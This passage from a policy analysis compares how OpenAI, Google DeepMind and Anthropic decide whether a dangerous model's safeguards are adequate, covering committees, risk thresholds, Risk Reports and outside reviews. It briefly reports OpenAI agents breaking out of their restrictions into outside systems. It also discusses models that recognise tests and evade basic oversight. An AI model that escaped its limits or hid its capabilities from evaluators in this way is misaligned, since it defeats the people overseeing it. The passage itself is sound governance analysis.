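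It is unclear whether the committee has the people to do so. In November 2025 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy nonprofit that has often criticised OpenAI, told the Associated Press that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. He thought the commitments could be "a really big deal" or "just be the words on paper". Christiano's arrival gives the SSC another member who can examine technical evidence himself, though a few part-time directors cannot check every test behind a release.

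The committee also relies on employees to raise problems that management has missed or played down. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the SSC and two other bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI defended the dismissals, alleging a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

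The three had an obvious interest in how people saw their dismissal, and they did not allege that anyone had kept the committee from seeing evidence about a release. Balesni had discussed part of his work with board members, so some information reached directors without passing through the chief executive. But if other employees now hesitate to do the same, the committee will depend more on what management tells it.

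### No public record of a halt

There appears to be no public record of the SSC delaying, changing or reversing a release. Kolter declined to say in 2025 whether it had ever had to, because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

The events of 2026 do not settle the matter. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it could strengthen security. OpenAI presented the pause as its own, and nothing public shows that the SSC ordered it. OpenAI then released Astra in early September, so the SSC did not block the release, although it may have asked for changes first. Several OpenAI agents had recently broken out of their restrictions and entered outside computer systems. As of September, Kolter had not commented publicly on these incidents, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for his view of the company's approach to safety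 since they occurred.

The committee may have used its power even though there is no public record of it doing so. Companies often move launch dates, and an outsider can't tell whether a model is three weeks late because of a chip shortage or an objection from Kolter. Management might also fix a problem because it expects the committee to object, so the committee could influence a release without using its power. But a committee that approved everything would leave the same public record.

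Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is a useful standard, but the SSC does not yet meet it. The committee could come closer to meeting it by publishing how many releases it has reviewed and how many it has delayed, which need not reveal anything sensitive about the models.

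### Whether the committee is an outside check

The best argument for the SSC is that its power has legal backing. A chief executive can set aside the Safety Advisory Group's advice, but overriding the SSC would mean breaking promises to two attorneys general, one of whom could take the matter to a named court. That prospect should affect what management proposes, even if the committee never halts anything. Christiano also seems unlikely to approve releases without scrutiny. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

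Critics doubt that the nonprofit is independent enough to use its powers. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The two boards overlap, and the OpenAI Foundation notes that Taylor chairs both. The agreements require only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the for-profit's board. One of them is the SSC's chair, and the agreements allow a year to arrange the second. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining both boards, but his own statement mentions only the nonprofit's.

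The nonprofit also held about 26% of OpenAI when the restructuring took effect, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to KPBS (2025). A halt that damaged the company's value would therefore shrink the nonprofit's funds. OpenAI's charter requires directors to ignore stockholders' interests when they decide on safety, but they also serve the nonprofit and may find its losses harder to ignore than those of other stockholders.

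Weissman overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within days, and only D'Angelo kept a seat among the directors who had removed him. The board had full legal authority to dismiss him but could not withstand the pressure from employees and investors. Since 2025 the attorneys general have had grounds to defend the SSC's authority if something similar happens, but they have no equivalent promise about its members. The nonprofit's board could therefore replace the people who had used the committee's powers, even if OpenAI left those powers intact.

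## Google DeepMind's written rule: an unnamed internal body accepts the risk

Before Google DeepMind can release a dangerous model, an internal body it calls the "appropriate governance function" has to accept the remaining risk. The company does not name the body's members.

The rule comes from version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, which appears to remain in force in December 2026. Version 3.1 was still the newest version on Google DeepMind's list in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has separate assessments for the two kinds of threshold that version 3.1 uses.

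### Two kinds of threshold

Google DeepMind begins by identifying ways its models could cause serious harm, and has settled on four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined area for AI research and misalignment. For each area, it works out the main routes to severe harm and sets the Critical Capability Level (CCL) at the minimum capability a model would need to follow one of them. Two areas also have a Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is significant but not severe.

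| Threshold | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift (TCL) | Help people with low to medium resources, creating a material risk of attacks that do significant harm | None stated |
| CBRN uplift (CCL) | Help the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Cyber uplift (CCL) | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
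| Harmful manipulation (CCL, exploratory) | Change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness (TCL) | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | None stated |
| AI research acceleration (CCL) | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 |
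| AI research automation (CCL) | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, a research organisation, on which higher levels protect a model's weights against stronger attackers. Google DeepMind added Level 2+, which takes RAND's second level and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

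The two CBRN thresholds differ only in the size of the harm, and Google DeepMind gives no figure for either "significant" or "severe". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, asked for a clearer line between the thresholds. In OpenAI's framework, "severe" harm starts at thousands of deaths, so a reader could tell that an attack that would kill 300 people fell short of it. Google DeepMind's framework gives a reader no way to tell which threshold would apply to a model that made such an attack more likely.

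For misuse, Google DeepMind measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. A model can therefore reach a threshold even if a rival already sells a model that gives the same help. The rival's model matters only later, when Google DeepMind decides whether to accept the risk.

### When staff test a model

The second step, inherent risk assessment, tests how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. Staff carry out a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. They rely mainly on "early warning evaluations", which test the model on threat scenarios with the extra software and computing power that a capable attacker might use. For AI research, they can also look at how much the company's own work has sped up. Google DeepMind doesn't expect any outsider to try harder than it does to get AI research out of its models, so its experience is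 good evidence.

Later versions of the same model need another full assessment only if they are meaningfully more capable and Google believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google may also skip the assessment for a small private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, provided the governance function finds the risk acceptable even if the model has crossed a threshold.

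Each CCL has an alert threshold set slightly below it, because a model might otherwise cross the CCL between assessments. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff analyse the risk and prepare a response plan. Most plans involve more safeguards, but if the model is still far from the CCL and the risk remains acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. A threshold that triggers too early does need adjusting, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether it was moved for that reason or for convenience.

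If staff conclude that a model has reached no threshold, Google DeepMind deems its risk acceptable without further steps. The safety case, the residual risk assessment and the governance function's review of that assessment all depend on this first finding. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) described treating a model as having reached a CCL whenever the company could not rule it out, a useful precaution that Version 3.1 of the framework does not include as a general rule.

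### When a safety case is necessary

Once a model reaches either kind of threshold, staff build safeguards, attack them in tests and estimate the risk that remains. This residual risk assessment is enough at a TCL, but Google DeepMind also requires a safety case at a CCL.

A residual risk assessment could consist of test results and an estimate, whereas a safety case has to connect the results to the conclusion, so that a reviewer can find any weak step. For example, if the argument assumes that a monitor will catch most disguised requests, the reviewer can ask what happens when it misses one. Requiring this extra work only for the gravest risks is reasonable, but it makes the choice between the two procedures depend on the line between "significant" and "severe".

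For the TCL on stealth and situational awareness, Google DeepMind can accept the risk because its safeguards work or, as an additional option, because it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. The additional option is weak here because a model that reaches this threshold can, by definition, recognise relevant details of its situation and get round basic oversight, so it may also be able to recognise a test and behave well during it. Stein-Perlman's objection to OpenAI's claims about misaligned models applies at least as strongly here.

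### What counts towards an "acceptable level"

Google DeepMind's glossary suggests that the thresholds determine what the company means by an acceptable level of risk. But the thresholds describe what a model can do without safeguards, and they include no figure for the risk that may remain once safeguards are in place.

What the company does provide is a list of things its staff could consider when they assess misuse:

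- how well the safeguards work, including refusals and resistance to jailbreaks
- how likely misuse is, how bad it would be, and whether the model might become more capable or someone might get round the safeguards
- how widely the company will release the model
- what other public models can do, and how well their developers protect them
- how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and with what results

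The fourth item lets a rival's weaker safeguards count in favour of release. Google DeepMind reasons that if similarly capable models have few mitigations, its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI's clause on lowering its safeguards requires a public announcement and protection stronger than the rival's, but Google DeepMind requires neither. One of Google DeepMind's examples describes a rival with less effective safeguards than its own, but the rule isn't limited to that case.

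The corresponding list for AI research and misalignment leaves out rivals' models. This makes sense, since a misaligned model that sabotages Google's own systems does the same damage whether or not another company has released a similar one.

Google DeepMind calls for proportionate safeguards, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Its explanations of its security levels show that it considers how stronger protection would affect innovation as well as how great the danger is. It recommends no more than Level 2+ for models that greatly assist cyberattacks, although it acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal them. It argues that better automated defences could limit the damage from a theft, so higher security and "the resulting costs to innovation" are probably not warranted. For manipulation, it considers the same costs along with the slower pace of the harm and the possibility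 of social defences.

Any developer has to make trade-offs like these, and Google DeepMind deserves some credit for writing them down. But slower innovation would hurt the company directly, while other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack. A decision-maker inside the company may therefore give innovation more weight than an outsider would, and the rule doesn't correct for this because it leaves "acceptable level" undefined.

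### Security below the recommended level

Protection of the weights has its own test, and Google DeepMind can pass it at a CCL in any of three ways:

1. The model has the recommended security level.
2. Google "otherwise" judges the security adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds what other models with similar capabilities or risks have.
3. Google judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

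The recommended level is therefore a default that the company can depart from. Suppose five developers with models at the CBRN threshold all protect their weights at Level 2. Each could call its own security adequate because the other four also use Level 2, and none would have to reach Level 2+. The third option departs further from the recommended level, since published weights have no protection against theft.

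Google DeepMind's defence is that security is a collective problem, since its own expensive protection achieves little if thieves can take an equally capable model from a careless competitor. The company expects its security to exceed the recommended levels in many cases, and it may well do so, but it has left itself free to do less. It assigns the decision on residual risk to the governance function but does not specify who judges whether lower security is adequate. It recommends no security level for the two TCLs, so their security depends entirely on that judgment.

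### Which activities need approval

For misuse risks, only external deployment needs the governance function's approval. Google's own staff do not need that approval to use a model that has crossed the CBRN threshold. Google DeepMind believes that background checks and access restrictions already address the risk of employees misusing such a model.

For AI research and misalignment, the governance function must also approve high-risk internal deployments. These are uses by Google employees that could enable a severe threat, such as having the model build internal security infrastructure or automate AI research. The September 2025 version covered "large scale" internal deployments. The new wording covers small but dangerous uses, such as five engineers letting a model rewrite access controls, but Google may now not review a very large internal deployment if it classes the deployment as routine.

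Google DeepMind's rule does not require approval for further development for either kind of risk. The company may keep training a model that could automate a Google research team, and the governance function need not decide anything until someone wants to release the model or give it high-risk work inside the company. The security test does apply during development, and all three ways of passing it remain available. OpenAI's rule as written is stricter here, since OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

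### The invented model under Google DeepMind's rule

For the hypothetical model, staff would first have to decide whether the likely biological attacks would do severe harm or only significant harm. If they chose "severe", the model would need a safety case and, by default, Level 2+ security. If they chose "significant", a residual risk assessment would be enough, with no recommended security level.

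Staff would then interpret the 97% refusal rate by testing jailbreaks as well as plain requests, and by considering monitoring and the size of the release. Suppose they estimate that the protected model would add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a severe attack if no other model offered the same help. Suppose they also think that nine in ten would-be attackers would otherwise use the rival's model and do just as much harm. On that reasoning, the release adds only about 1 in 100,000, even though the safeguards are no better.

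The lower figure would also depend on a competitor's safeguards staying weak. If the competitor fixed them a month later, most of those attackers might turn to the invented model, and the added risk could rise towards 1 in 10,000. Google DeepMind provides for staff to update their assessment after release and requires them to send any material change in a safety case back to the governance function. But it doesn't specifically require a new decision when a competitor's safeguards improve.

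The governance function could accept either figure or reject both, because the rule sets no maximum acceptable risk. It could also favour a private release to a few vetted laboratories, since a smaller deployment may carry much less risk. Under OpenAI's rule, the chief executive could release the model to everyone while the Safety Advisory Group was still asking for more tests. Google DeepMind could not do this, because its rule allows external deployment "only after" the governance function has accepted the risk.

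The written rule formally gives the governance function a veto, but how much the veto restrains Google depends on who holds it. A committee of safety specialists with secure positions might refuse a launch that the product team badly wanted, but the rule also allows the "function" to be the executive in charge of the launch.

### How the wording changed

The first version of the framework, Google DeepMind (2024), did not name anyone to judge the safeguards, but it was firmer than later versions in some other respects. If a model reached the warning level before its safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take additional steps, such as more precise tests, to ensure the model did not cross a CCL unprotected.

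Version 1.0 also described four levels of deployment safeguards. Developers at the third level would aim to keep incidents "below a prespecified amount" and would release the model only after showing that the safeguards met a robustness target. This standard is much closer to a definite pass mark than "acceptable level" is. But the levels were illustrative, and the company had not yet decided which level each dangerous capability would require, so it never committed to using the target for a particular model.

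In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) required an "appropriate corporate governance body" to find the safety case adequate before the company made a model generally available. It also gave three examples of bodies that would approve response plans when a model reached an alert threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was applying the framework. The words "such as" and "and/or" left the division of work unclear, and the company did not state which council would judge a safety case.

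Seven months later, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) removed the names and replaced "corporate governance body" with "governance function", a term that could cover a committee, a department or a single executive. It also dropped the section on governance and the statement in version 2.0 that a response plan might put deployment or development on hold. At the same time, the company widened the review from general availability to all external deployments. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that the review would also cover large-scale internal use of models at the thresholds for AI research.

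Google DeepMind also removed some of the numbers. Version 1.0 gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research, and version 2.0 gave a doubling of the overall rate of AI progress. Since version 3.0, the threshold has referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

Version 3.1 strengthened several parts of the rule. Google DeepMind removed the words "for example", which had introduced Version 3.0's conditions for accepting a dangerous model. The new TCLs cover risks below the severe level. The change for misalignment is mixed. Version 3.0 had two exploratory CCLs for models able to undermine human control, but no rule for accepting the risk from them. The company turned the lower CCL into the present TCL and added a procedure for accepting the risk. It dropped the higher CCL, which described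 a model that could undermine control even while Google monitored its reasoning.

### Who the "appropriate governance function" might be

Version 3.1 again has a governance section, a single paragraph of three sentences. Google DeepMind describes its internal governance structure as "well-established and comprehensive", with responsibilities "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". The structure includes "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures to ensure appropriate oversight". The paragraph does not name a body or an office-holder.

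Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February on its responsible AI work, offers a better clue. Google DeepMind has a Launch Review forum, "which approves model releases". Applications built on the models go through other reviews. The forum is the most likely candidate for the governance function, at least for external deployments, but Google does not say that they are the same body. High-risk internal uses also need the function's approval, and another body may handle them because they are not launches in the ordinary sense.

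Google does not appear to have published who sits on the forum, who appoints them, how they vote, or whether they have ever refused a release. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the people who approve a model also manage its development.

The same report describes a more senior group, the AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and the board of its parent company, Alphabet. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI as capable as people across most kinds of work. The council advises management and the board on long-term opportunities and risks. Google doesn't describe it as approving or stopping releases, so it has no known power like that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

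There is also no published right of appeal. The "escalation procedures" could let a safety reviewer take an objection to someone more senior, which would be a useful protection, but they could equally let a product manager take a refusal to an executive who might reverse it. If the forum rejected the invented model, an outsider could not tell from the rule whether that decision could be reversed, or by whom.

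People outside Google have no guaranteed part in the decision. The company may involve outside experts or governments when it thinks this is appropriate. If a model that reaches a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities where this would help safety. Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether the people who apply the rule also approve its revisions.

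### Google's reasons for flexibility

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the framework's governance section "thin" because it does not identify who makes each decision or who can stop a release, or explain how the company settles disputes between its teams. It praised the framework's TCLs, higher security standard and clearer procedure. It also tentatively welcomed Google DeepMind's decision not to write a separate document for legal compliance, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic.

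Google DeepMind says it keeps its rules flexible because the science of AI risk assessment is immature and it can't always anticipate which safeguards a more capable model will need. It may therefore choose them when the model reaches a threshold. The company also says safeguards have to suit the product, because a filter that works in a public chatbot may be useless in a tool for professional biologists. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) argues that matching protection to risk helps the company balance safety against access and innovation.

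These are good arguments against fixing every safeguard in advance. A developer that committed in 2024 to a particular filter might now be maintaining it against attacks its designers had never considered. The arguments are less persuasive as a defence of the phrase "acceptable level", because Google DeepMind could set a provisional limit on risk and revise it publicly as the science improved.

A company can be unsure how to measure biological risk and still know who chairs a committee, so that uncertainty is almost no reason to leave the decision-maker unnamed. If anything, knowing who decides matters more when the standard relies heavily on judgment. OpenAI's standard is about as vague, yet its framework names the chief executive as the decision-maker.

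Google DeepMind could state in a few sentences which body accepts the risk, which office-holders sit on it and who can reverse its decision, without committing the company to a particular safeguard. Google might reasonably answer that committees change often in a large company, so a published list would soon be out of date, but it could deal with this by identifying members by position. Google DeepMind also revised its framework twice in the 14 months after it named the three councils, and could have corrected any names that had changed.

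## Anthropic's written rule as the point of comparison

At Anthropic, two people declare safeguards adequate: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), an employee who runs the company's safety framework. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, usually learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on risks that other developers' models already create.

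The framework is version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic last updated its web page about the policy on 2 December, and version 3.4 still appears to be in force. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic covers its legal duties in separate documents.

### From risk report to decision

Anthropic makes its case in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a set date, along with any internal models that pose much greater risks than those in earlier reports. Staff experts describe each threat, the models' capabilities and the safeguards in place. They then estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment. The chief executive and the RSO then "make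 the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release.

| Decision | Must approve | Comments or advises | Learns afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary Risk Report and the plans based on it | Chief executive and RSO | Staff, and usually some outsiders | Board and Trust |
| A Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead | Chief executive, RSO, board and Trust | Staff, and usually some outsiders | – |
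| The choice of outside reviewers | Trust | Board | – |
| A change to the policy | Board, on a proposal from the chief executive and RSO | Trust | – |

Risk Reports follow a schedule, so Anthropic can release a model between them. If that model is significantly more capable than any whose main risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, Anthropic must publish an analysis of it, but does not have to show the analysis to the board or the Trust first. A model released the week after one report could be in use for months before either body receives a full report that covers it.

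### The Responsible Scaling Officer and the Trust

The RSO approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, receives complaints about violations, and interprets the policy's wording. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the role in October 2024 from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, according to AI Productivity. Because the chief executive and the RSO make the decision together, the RSO could in principle refuse to approve a release. Anthropic does not specify what happens if the two disagree. A co-founder may be harder to push aside than an ordinary manager, but is still an executive of the company seeking to release the model.

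Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023. Its trustees can elect a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. Under the original design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The Trust's role in safety decisions is narrower. It receives regular briefings, and since April 2026 it has been able to require an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, according to Anthropic's change log. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, it has no general power to halt a release. If the trustees disliked an ordinary release, they could order a review, complain, or eventually elect different directors, but the model would stay on sale in the meantime.

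Anthropic also relies on its staff to notice problems. At least 200 employees must receive each Risk Report without redactions, and employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. At least one board member must receive any complaint about the RSO. Until July 2026, all staff with regular security clearance were entitled to the full report. Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the evidence had become too sensitive to share so widely.

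### What counts as adequate

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer must decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Anthropic doesn't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. It describes catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harm, such as a threat to human existence, but doesn't specify a minimum number of deaths, as OpenAI does when defining severe harm.

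The policy is more definite about biological and chemical weapons. Once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as robust as its existing ones, which it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers. The classifiers must be at least as hard to defeat as the company's first "Constitutional Classifiers". This gives Anthropic a minimum to measure its protections against, which OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" and Google DeepMind's "acceptable level" do not provide. Anthropic still chooses how to measure robustness, and a classifier that was good enough in 2025 may not stop attackers in 2027.

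The policy's most exact figures concern AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold reached if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation and seems likely to lead to still faster progress. It illustrates the doubling with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so the pace has doubled if that gain arrives in one year. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not be enough, since that does not necessarily double progress.

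This threshold is unusually precise, but it measures capability, not safeguards. For safeguards on models that cross it, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, and someone must judge whether the argument is strong. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally make that judgment for every leading developer, but its own policy leaves it to its chief executive and RSO.

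### The invented model under Anthropic's rule

The hypothetical model helps novices with a known biological threat, so it would need protections at least as good as ASL-3. To check whether it had them, staff would have to attack its classifiers and compare the results with those for Anthropic's earlier classifiers. A 97% refusal rate would not be enough to show this.

Who must approve would then depend on the argument for release. If staff conclude that refusals and monitoring together keep the risk low, the chief executive and RSO can approve the release themselves. But staff might instead think that the risk across the industry is high and that this model adds little because a rival already sells a less protected one. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report.

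This constrains the argument from marginal risk, and Google DeepMind's rule has no equivalent. But Anthropic's managers prepare the report, and they can avoid the extra approval by arguing that the risk is low in absolute terms. The policy does not specify who decides whether marginal risk has played a "major role".

### The promise Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Keeping that promise could have meant stopping work while they carried on. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model that was well short of the policy's danger thresholds, or one that had crossed a threshold and had the required safeguards. If it could not put those safeguards in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level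 in the meantime.

Anthropic removed this unconditional promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for the company's own security, safeguards and research. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments, but it publicly grades its progress on them. Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent, and the Risk Reports are the main result.

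Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to the public depends on every developer's models. If a careful company pauses and careless ones do not, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument has force, particularly if a pause would last for years and nobody else would join. It is weaker against a two-month pause to repair a safeguard, which might cost the company some sales without changing who leads the field. The old promise also put pressure on Anthropic to finish its safeguards on time, because an unready safeguard could hold up a launch, whereas missing a public goal is embarrassing but the launch can still go ahead.

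Anthropic did keep some promises to delay, and both depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

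Neither promise covers a close race between companies that know little about one another's safeguards. In such a race, Anthropic would have no clear lead and no strong evidence that its rivals were safe, so it would have no duty to delay. It had this situation in mind when it dropped the old promise. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this leaves the choice with the company.

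### When outsiders must review a Risk Report

Anthropic must obtain an outside review if the Trust asks for one, which it can do at any time. It must also obtain one when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted". A model counts as highly capable if the company concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report counts as significantly redacted if the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February version, called the capability condition a very high bar. A model that was extremely dangerous in biology but no great help to AI researchers would not meet it.

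Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewers need expertise in testing dangerous models and may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. Their income and reputation should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. These rules are much more specific than OpenAI's rules on outside opinions.

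In a compulsory review, reviewers see everything in the report except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They must keep trade secrets confidential but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic and its redactions. Anthropic expects to answer their follow-up questions, but the policy does not entitle them to inspect the test results behind the report.

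However, the review ordinarily comes after the chief executive and RSO have made their decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later.

A negative review does not block anything. Reviewers can recommend ways to reduce risk, but the chief executive does not have to follow their recommendations, withdraw a model or wait for their conclusions. Anthropic wants the public and its own employees to take the reviews seriously, so the reviews' influence depends on how much trouble a negative one would cause. About once a year, another outside organisation must check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether it made good decisions.

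### The activation of ASL-3 in May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but could no longer rule this out, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Staff did not have to prove the danger first, and the company accepted that the safeguards might turn out to be unnecessary.

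Eight days earlier, Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard that the model had to meet, so that ASL-3 no longer required preventing theft by sophisticated insiders, whether acting alone or for a state. It reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than from stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. This reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic changed the requirement just before judging whether the requirement had been met, and outsiders had no say in either decision.

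Anthropic's safeguards were in place for customers but did not cover everyone. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months while its bioweapon classifiers were off (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It downgraded its February verdict as a result. The disclosure is good evidence that Risk Reports can bring out embarrassing facts, but it also means that the earlier verdict had rested on a mistaken picture of the company's safeguards.

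### What METR disputed

METR has reviewed one section, on risks from automated research, in two Risk Reports. In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or its weaker models automating research. METR was allowed to see some non-public evidence, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. When it published the review in May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The policy did not require Anthropic to restrict Opus 4.6 while it made the revisions.

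METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the most recent review, was published on 5 November and covers the August report. METR saw a private version of the report and extensive other data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. Its main disagreement was over Anthropic's early warning threshold, which METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed already.

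Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This resembles the policy's threshold but does not by itself meet it, because Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI.

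On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Anthropic therefore moved towards METR's view within a week without conceding the point about the July models.

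The distinction could affect the next review. The compulsory procedure applies when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic could argue that it does not have such a model yet. If the company instead treats its November finding as sufficient and heavily redacts the next Risk Report, due by February 2027, this rule will require an outside review for the first time.

### The critics' case and Anthropic's answer

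In November, as Anthropic prepared to list its shares, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement in which leading figures condemned the company for a "reckless race". Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, object to Anthropic's race towards AI that can build itself. Anthropic's written rule gives the charge some support, because it no longer requires the company to stop when rivals are close behind and its own safeguards are not ready.

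Other critics give the company more credit. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, began as a sceptic of the Risk Reports and changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he welcomed how much alarming information Anthropic had chosen to disclose, but noted that by August the Trust had not used its power to request an outside review. In October, he argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation demands.

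Amodei (2026) addressed the charge of racing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He wrote that Anthropic's strategy is to set an example that others feel pressure to follow, and that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He acknowledged that leading the field gives a company more influence but also speeds the field up. He still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. But he now wants the industry to slow down, with legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.

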